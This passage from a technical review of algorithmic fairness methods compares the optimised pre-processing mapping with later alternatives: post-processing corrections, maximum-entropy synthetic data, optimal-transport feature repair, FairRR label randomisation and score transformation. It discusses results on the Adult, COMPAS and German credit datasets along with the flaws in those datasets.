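An engineer can also leave the data unchanged and correct the finished model's predictions. Evidence is divided on whether this works better. Islam and colleagues found that such corrections were on average 2 to 5% less accurate than earlier interventions with the same fairness goal. They say this is because a correction made so late cannot use a person's other attributes.

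Cruz and Hardt (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, after evaluating thousands of models on several datasets. They took the most accurate model available and adjusted its predictions to make error rates more equal across groups. No other method they could feasibly test achieved a better combination of fairness and accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt attribute earlier findings to two mistakes. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, and had compared methods that reached different levels of fairness. The COMPAS results of Islam and colleagues illustrate the second mistake. The optimised mapping was four percentage points more accurate than the reject option, but its ratio was only 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the reject option. Some or all of its lead in accuracy may reflect a smaller correction.

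The study by Cruz and Hardt is the more careful comparison, but it concerns equal error rates, so it does not settle which approach is better for statistical parity, the aim of Calmon and colleagues. For parity, the Adult results favour the reject option and the German credit results favour the mapping. Someone considering the mapping should try a simple correction of predictions first, since it takes little time and needs no distortion function. However, a correction such as the reject option requires knowing each new person's group, as does the mapping when it is applied to new people.

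### What accuracy means when the labels may be wrong

All these studies score accuracy against the recorded labels, so even a perfect model would lose measured accuracy if it had to predict the favourable outcome at the same rate for each group. In Adult, women make up about a third of the records, and their high-income rate is about 20 percentage points lower than men's. A model that predicted every income label correctly would have to change its predictions for at least 7% of people to give both groups the same rate. For COMPAS, the corresponding figure is about 6%.

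An imperfect model can lose less than this, because it may already have been wrong about some of the people concerned. But the calculation shows that a loss of a few points could mean either that a method has damaged the predictions or that it has corrected bad labels. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They could get a clearer answer by starting with labels they trust, adding a known bias, and checking whether a model trained on the corrected data recovers the original labels.

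Accuracy scores are still informative when two methods reach the same level of parity, because the method whose predictions match the records more often has probably kept more useful information.

### Defects in the standard datasets

COMPAS records re-offending only when the authorities catch it. Islam and colleagues point out that the tool's developers relied on historical arrest data, although the police watch some populations more closely than others. In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein also showed that ProPublica's dataset applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not re-offend, which raised the apparent rate of re-offending from about 36% to 45%. A mapping optimised on these data therefore starts from label rates that are too high.

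Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and its labels record whether each person earned more than $50,000. These labels are not decisions, so equalising them does not correspond to any choice that a bank or employer makes. The $50,000 cut-off is also arbitrary. Frances Ding and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is unusually high for women and Black people, of whom only about one in nine earned more. They offered newer census data with adjustable cut-offs as a replacement.

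The German credit data are even less suitable for tests that protect sex. Ulrike Grömping reported in 2019 that the standard documentation is wrong and that women who are or have been married share a code with single men, so the sex of many applicants cannot be recovered. The mapping did well on this dataset, with a ratio of 0.99 and a loss of one point in accuracy, but that ratio may not compare men with women at all.

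The studies also reuse the same few datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of studies on different datasets would be. Most test the mapping on only a handful of coarse features per person. Real lenders use many more variables, which slow the optimisation and make frequencies harder to estimate reliably. None of the experiments shows how the method performs on such data.

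### Use outside research

There is no documented case of an organisation using the optimised mapping to make real decisions about loans, jobs or bail. Anyone can use it through AIF360, but that is weak evidence that anyone does. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that use fairness software. Of these, 37.9% changed the training data in some way. Resampling was the most common, at 20.7%, while 6.9% used LFR and 17.2% used some form of data transformation, a category broad enough to include the optimised mapping. Even if some of those projects used it, public code does not show whether anyone acted on the resulting predictions.

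## Later methods that change parts of the design

Calmon and colleagues ended their April 2017 preprint by predicting many extensions with other measures of utility, discrimination and individual change. Later researchers replaced whole parts of the method, such as the table of probabilities, the sorting of features into bands and the changes to features. Most of their methods still bring the groups' outcomes closer together while preserving as much as possible of the original data or the model's accuracy, but few let the user limit how much each record changes.

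### One distribution instead of a table

The table of probabilities becomes unmanageably large when a dataset has many features. Aswani and Olfat (2019), in *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems*, find the same problem in methods that optimise over distributions generally. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, avoid it by learning a single distribution over all combinations of group, features and label, and drawing a synthetic dataset from it. The new records therefore no longer correspond to the old ones.

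They start from a reference distribution, the prior, in which the groups already have equal label rates:

q = C × u + (1 − C) × w.

Here w is the original data, reweighted so that the groups have the same label rates and the same size. The uniform distribution u gives every combination the same probability, so combinations missing from the data can also occur. The user chooses C between 0 and 1, and the main experiments use 0.5.

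The method then looks for the distribution p that has the smallest KL divergence from q and matches certain averages. These can be the averages in the original data, except that each group makes up half of the records. The solution has the form

p(z) = q(z) × exp(λ · z) / Σ q(z′) × exp(λ · z′),

where z lists a record's yes-or-no values, λ contains one number per variable, and the sum covers all combinations. This is a maximum-entropy method. If q were uniform, p would be the most evenly spread distribution with the required averages.

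For data with twenty yes-or-no features, a group and a label, λ has 22 numbers, while the original table has 8.8 trillion entries. The user needs the reweighted records as well as λ. Celis and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find λ in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

In the loan example, this compression loses part of the link between group and neighbourhood. With C = 0.5, the prior has an approval rate of 47.5% in each group, and λ brings both rates to the original average of 45%. But the share of group A living in the north falls from 80% to 65% because half of the prior is uniform, and matching the averages of single variables does not restore the link. A smaller C would preserve more of it.

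Celis and colleagues compared their method with the optimised mapping by training decision trees on the output of each. The ratio in this table is the lower of the two groups' rates of a given prediction divided by the higher:

| Data and protected attribute | Method | Ratio | Accuracy | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | None | 0.36 | 80% | – |
| | Optimised mapping | 0.97 | 77% | 62 s |
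| | Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 76% | 10 s |
| Small COMPAS, race | None | 0.75 | 66% | – |
| | Optimised mapping | 0.85 | 58% | 25 s |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.94 | 65% | 2.6 s |
| Large COMPAS, race | None | 0.72 | 66% | – |
| | Optimised mapping | Too large to run | | |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.91 | 63% | 40 s |

The large version of COMPAS has 19 attributes with about 140 billion possible combinations of values, so the original table would need roughly 10²² entries for two groups. On the two smaller datasets, the new method's main advantage is speed, although it also did clearly better on race in COMPAS. Celis and colleagues describe the optimised mapping as limited to exact parity, which overlooks the tolerance ε.

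Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. If the label rates in the prior have a ratio of at least τ, the ratio in the final distribution is at least

τ − 4g(1 + τ) / (C + 4g),

where g is the largest difference between p and q in the share of people who belong to a given group and have the label in question. For gender in the Adult data, this guarantees a ratio of only 0.23, whereas the measured ratio was 0.97. In the loan example, the guarantee is 0.82 and the actual ratio is 1.

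The method does not limit the change to each record, because a synthetic record does not replace any particular original. In this respect it resembles random replacement, which the distortion limits of Calmon and colleagues are meant to prevent. But the trained model uses new applicants' true features, rather than another person's, and does not require their group.

Celis and colleagues add that the owner of the data can publish synthetic records and keep the originals private. This protection is incomplete, because an unusual person's exact record can reappear in the synthetic data. With C = 0.5, half of the prior's probability lies on combinations that belong to real people.

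### Moving continuous features to a common distribution

Sorting features into bands loses information. A user can avoid this by treating the features as numbers and shifting them until both groups have the same distribution. Michael Feldman and colleagues did this in 2015 for one feature at a time. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues did it for several features together in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018).

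Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. The cost here is the average squared distance that people's features move, and the lowest possible cost is the squared Wasserstein distance, W². If μ_A and μ_B are the two groups' feature distributions and π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, the common target is the distribution ν that minimises

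π_A × W²(μ_A, ν) + π_B × W²(μ_B, ν).

This target is called the barycentre. With a single feature, everyone keeps their rank within their group and receives the weighted average of the two groups' values at that rank. Suppose the groups are equally large and the 90th percentile of income is 80,000 in group A and 60,000 in group B. After the repair, people at that percentile in either group have an income of 70,000.

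When the data have several features, a linear program matches people in one group with people in the other, and both members of each pair move to the same point between them. If the groups differ in size, one person may have several partners. Earlier methods in effect averaged these partners into one replacement, which leaves the two groups' distributions slightly different. Del Barrio and colleagues instead keep a weighted copy of the person for each partner, which makes the distributions identical.

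Any model that uses only the repaired features then selects both groups at the same rate. This is stricter than the original constraint on label rates, and it leaves the training labels unchanged.

#### The bound on lost accuracy

Using the barycentre as the target minimises the right-hand side of a bound that del Barrio and colleagues derive:

loss of accuracy ≤ 2√2 × K × √(π_A × W²(μ_A, ν) + π_B × W²(μ_B, ν)).

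K is the highest rate at which the chance of a favourable label changes with the features. The loss compares the best model that uses the repaired features with the best model that uses the original features and the group.

The proof has a gap, however. The bound is meant for a model that uses only the repaired features, but the proof uses a model that applies a different rule to each group. Suppose both groups in the loan example lived in the same places. Their features would already match, so the bound would imply no loss. But a model that uses the group can be right 65% of the time, by approving group A and refusing group B, while a model without it can be right at most 55% of the time, by refusing everyone. The bound holds if the model may use the group, but then the repair no longer guarantees parity.

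#### Partial repair by chance

Full repair may reduce accuracy too much. One compromise is to move everyone's values only part of the way to the barycentre, but del Barrio and colleagues show that this can fail to hide the group at all. If one group's values lie between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10, the two ranges still do not overlap after the values have moved 95% of the way, so a model can identify everyone's group.

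Random repair is a later method that, like the method of Calmon and colleagues, uses a randomised mapping. Each record takes its fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise stays as it is. The total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions is then at most 1 − λ.

del Barrio and colleagues trained models on five numerical features from the Adult data and applied the repair only to the 2,500 people in the test set. Full repair raised the ratio between women's and men's high-income predictions from about 0.5 to 1. With logistic regression, the error rate barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.8%. With a random forest, which had been more accurate to begin with, it rose from 16.8% to 20.5%. To reach the 80% level with logistic regression, random repair needed λ = 0.3 and partial movement needed 0.55, with error rates of 20.7% and 21.4%.

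Random repair keeps a simple version of the individual limit, because no record changes with a probability above λ. This matches a distortion limit of λ when every change counts as a distortion of 1. But random repair doesn't limit how far a record moves when it does change. Because it minimises average movement, it can move a few people's records a long way.

It also needs features for which a midpoint makes sense. If the loan example codes north as 1 and south as 0, the barycentre puts 60% of each group at one half, which doesn't correspond to either neighbourhood. The bank also has to know each new applicant's group to apply the right shift.

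### Changing only the labels

A user can avoid altering anyone's features by randomising only the labels. To lose as little accuracy as possible, it helps to know the most accurate decision rule that keeps the gap between groups within a limit.

#### The most accurate rule under a parity limit

Let η be the chance that an applicant has the favourable label, given their features and group. With no fairness limit, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose η is above one half. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that under a limit on the difference in approval rates, the best rule still uses a cut-off, but a different one for each group. If group A has the higher approval rate, the rule approves

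- members of group A if η > 1/2 + t/(2p_A),
- members of group B if η > 1/2 − t/(2p_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, and t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit.

Approving an applicant instead of refusing them adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct predictions. Approving someone from group A also widens the gap in approval rates, by an amount proportional to 1/p_A, whereas approving someone from group B narrows it. The number t is the weight given to widening the gap, and the rule approves everyone whose gain in accuracy exceeds the weighted increase in the gap. The formal proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms.

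If the groups are equally large and t = 0.1, the cut-offs are 60% and 40%. If group A makes up 90% of applicants and t = 0.02, the cut-offs are about 51% and 40%, because the smaller group's cut-off moves nine times as far. The lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further one-point reduction in the gap raises that error rate by at least as much as the one before.

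These formulas assume that hardly anyone is exactly at the cut-off. With only a few coarse features, many people can be exactly there, and the best rule may have to choose among them at random. The best rule may also be unattractive, as in the loan example, where the most accurate rule with exactly equal approval rates refuses everyone.

#### Randomised response

In randomised response, a survey technique dating from 1965, respondents to a sensitive question flip their answer with a known probability, so nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) applies this technique to training labels, with flip probabilities chosen so that a model with an ordinary cut-off of one half makes the same decisions as the best rule with separate cut-offs for each group.

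Approvals in group A become refusals with probability t/(p_A + t), refusals in group B become approvals with probability t/(p_B + t), and all other labels stay the same. Let θ = p_A/(p_A + t) be the probability that an approval in group A stays an approval. The chance that someone in group A has a favourable label after the flips is θη. This exceeds one half exactly when η > 1/(2θ), which equals the cut-off 1/2 + t/(2p_A). The argument for group B is the same with approvals and refusals exchanged.

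With equal groups and t = 0.1, the computer flips one sixth of group A's approvals and one sixth of group B's refusals. In the loan example, this leaves approval labels for 50% of group A and 41.7% of group B. The altered labels therefore do not have to satisfy parity, which the group constraint of Calmon and colleagues requires. The later method aims for equal decisions after the cut-off, which the original method does not control.

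To find t, the algorithm trains a model, measures the gap in its decisions and adjusts t, halving the search interval each time. This takes longer than reweighing but involves no large table. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, logistic regression gave these averages:

| Data | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 18.8 points | 0.7 points | 84.1% | 82.0% |
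| COMPAS, race | 28.3 points | 2.7 points | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Law school admissions, race | 6.0 points | 0.6 points | 78.7% | 78.5% |

On Adult, resampling kept more accuracy, at 83.6%, but left a gap of 9.1 points. When FairRR was given looser limits of 4, 8, 12 or 16 points on Adult, its average gap was within 0.1 points of the limit. With other flip probabilities, FairRR can target equal error rates among people with the same true label, a criterion that the original method leaves out.

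No flip probability exceeds one half, but the user cannot set a lower maximum. Adding one would be easy. If each label's flip probability can be at most c, then t can be at most c × p/(1 − c), where p is the smaller group's share, and the problem is infeasible if parity requires a larger t. The smaller group's labels would reach the limit first. In the example with 90% of applicants in group A and t = 0.02, the method flips 17% of group B's refusals but only 2% of group A's approvals.

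FairRR loses the ability to protect certain kinds of record. Within a group, it is as likely to reverse the strongest applicant's approval as the weakest applicant's. The proof that FairRR leads to the best rule assumes that the final model uses group membership, which may be unlawful. The method also handles only two groups and a yes-or-no label.

### Transforming scores

Three of the original inventors took a different route. A score is a model's estimate of the probability of the favourable label. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, replace each original score r(x) with a new score r′(x) that minimises

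E[−r(X) log r′(X) − (1 − r(X)) log(1 − r′(X))]

subject to

|E[r′(X) | d] − E[r′(X)]| ≤ ε, for every group d.

The first expression is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between two distributions of features and labels, one with the original labels and one with the new labels, which was also the objective in the April 2017 experiment on defendants. The constraint limits the difference between average scores, though the method also accepts a limit on their ratio.

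The solution is a formula:

r′ = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ), or r′ = r if μ = 0,

where

μ(x) = Σ λ_d × (p(d | x)/p(d) − 1), summed over the groups.

A positive μ lowers the score and a negative μ raises it. If someone's features give no information about their group, p(d | x) equals p(d), μ is 0 and the score stays the same. The method again uses convex optimisation, but it has to find only one number λ_d for each group. Among people with the same μ, a higher original score still means a higher new one.

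In the loan example, if the model uses the group, everyone in group A has a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B has 0.3. Exact parity requires μ = 0.61 for group A and −0.61 for group B, which brings both scores to 0.45. If the model uses only the neighbourhood, the original scores are 0.54 in the north and 0.36 in the south. With ε = 0.03, these scores become about 0.50 and about 0.40, and the average scores are 0.48 for group A and 0.42 for group B.

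Calmon and colleagues' optimisation problem is non-convex when the model may not use the group, as in the second case. Wei and colleagues avoid this by leaving the features unchanged and optimising only the label rule. Working out the transformation requires the group, but the bank does not have to ask new applicants for it.

Wei and colleagues also found that, under their measures, altering the features as well as the scores cannot improve the trade-off between fairness and utility, because both the objective and the constraint depend only on the scores. This is a strong argument against the most objectionable step in the original method, which assesses new people on features that are not their own.

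A user can use the new scores directly as predictions or to relabel training data. The second option works only if whoever trains the model does so competently and in good faith, so that its predictions approximate r′. Wei and colleagues compared their method with ten existing ones and found that it gave better trade-offs for AUC and for the Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities. For the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions, it was competitive but not clearly better.

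Score transformation also drops the individual limit, and drawing new labels from the scores can violate it badly. The new label depends on the old one only through the score. If everyone has a score of 0.45, an applicant whom the bank approved has a 55% chance of being relabelled as refused. The original method would allow this only if the budget were at least 0.55.

### Correcting before or after the model

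An organisation that cannot retrain its model can instead alter the model's input features or its predictions. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) compares these two options theoretically. Altering the features resembles the apply-time mapping, except that the organisation does not train a new model on altered data.

They also turn the original optimisation around. They set a limit L on the expected error of the predictions and look for the random change to the features that leaves the least discrimination:

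minimise D_f(P(ỹ | y, A), P(ỹ | y, B)) subject to E[d(Y, Ỹ)] ≤ L.

Here ỹ is the final prediction, and D_f is a distance between the predictions for members of groups A and B with the same true label y. D_f can be KL divergence or total variation, and choosing total variation makes the problem a linear program. The same approach works for statistical parity. Although they call d a distortion function, it measures how wrong a prediction is, not how much a record has changed.

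The result is the lowest discrimination that any change to the features can achieve with that model and error limit L. If L is too low, no solution exists. Above a certain value of L, discrimination can fall to zero. Between these values, each equal increase in L reduces discrimination by no more than the one before. The lowest possible error can be below the model's original error, because changing the inputs can make up for a poor model.

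#### When changing the features is better

Khodadadian and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels, changing the features can imitate every possible correction of the predictions if and only if the model is certain to approve one kind of applicant and certain to refuse another. To approve someone, the system gives the model the features of an applicant it always approves. This replaces the person's entire record with someone else's, which a distortion limit would normally forbid.

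Their second result gives conditions under which changing the features is strictly better than correcting the predictions. For each group, correct predictions of either kind must be more common than errors of either kind. The model must also score some type of applicant too low or too high, for example people in the disadvantaged group who are more likely qualified than not but do not receive the highest score. Changing the features can then achieve a lower error than any correction of the predictions, with less discrimination than the most accurate correction.

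Suppose a model refuses every applicant from the south, although southerners in group B with steady jobs usually repay their loans. A correction that uses only the applicant's group and the model's decision cannot distinguish them from other refused applicants in group B. A system that uses the applicants' features can identify them and replace their address with a northern one in the model's input, which reduces both the errors and the gap between groups.

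Changing the features does better in this comparison because the rival correction uses only the group and the yes-or-no prediction. A correction based on the model's score uses more information, so this result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding that adjusting a good model's predictions works best for equal error rates. If the organisation can retrain the model, it can also remove the mistake directly. Khodadadian and colleagues did not test their method on data.

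They do offer a stricter version, which limits the expected error for every combination of features:

E[d(Y, Ỹ) | x] ≤ L, for every x.

The constraint is still linear, and like the distortion budget it prevents the method from accepting bad results for a rare kind of person to improve the average. But it only limits wrong predictions, so the method can still replace all of the features in an applicant's record with false ones, as long as the model then makes the right prediction often enough.
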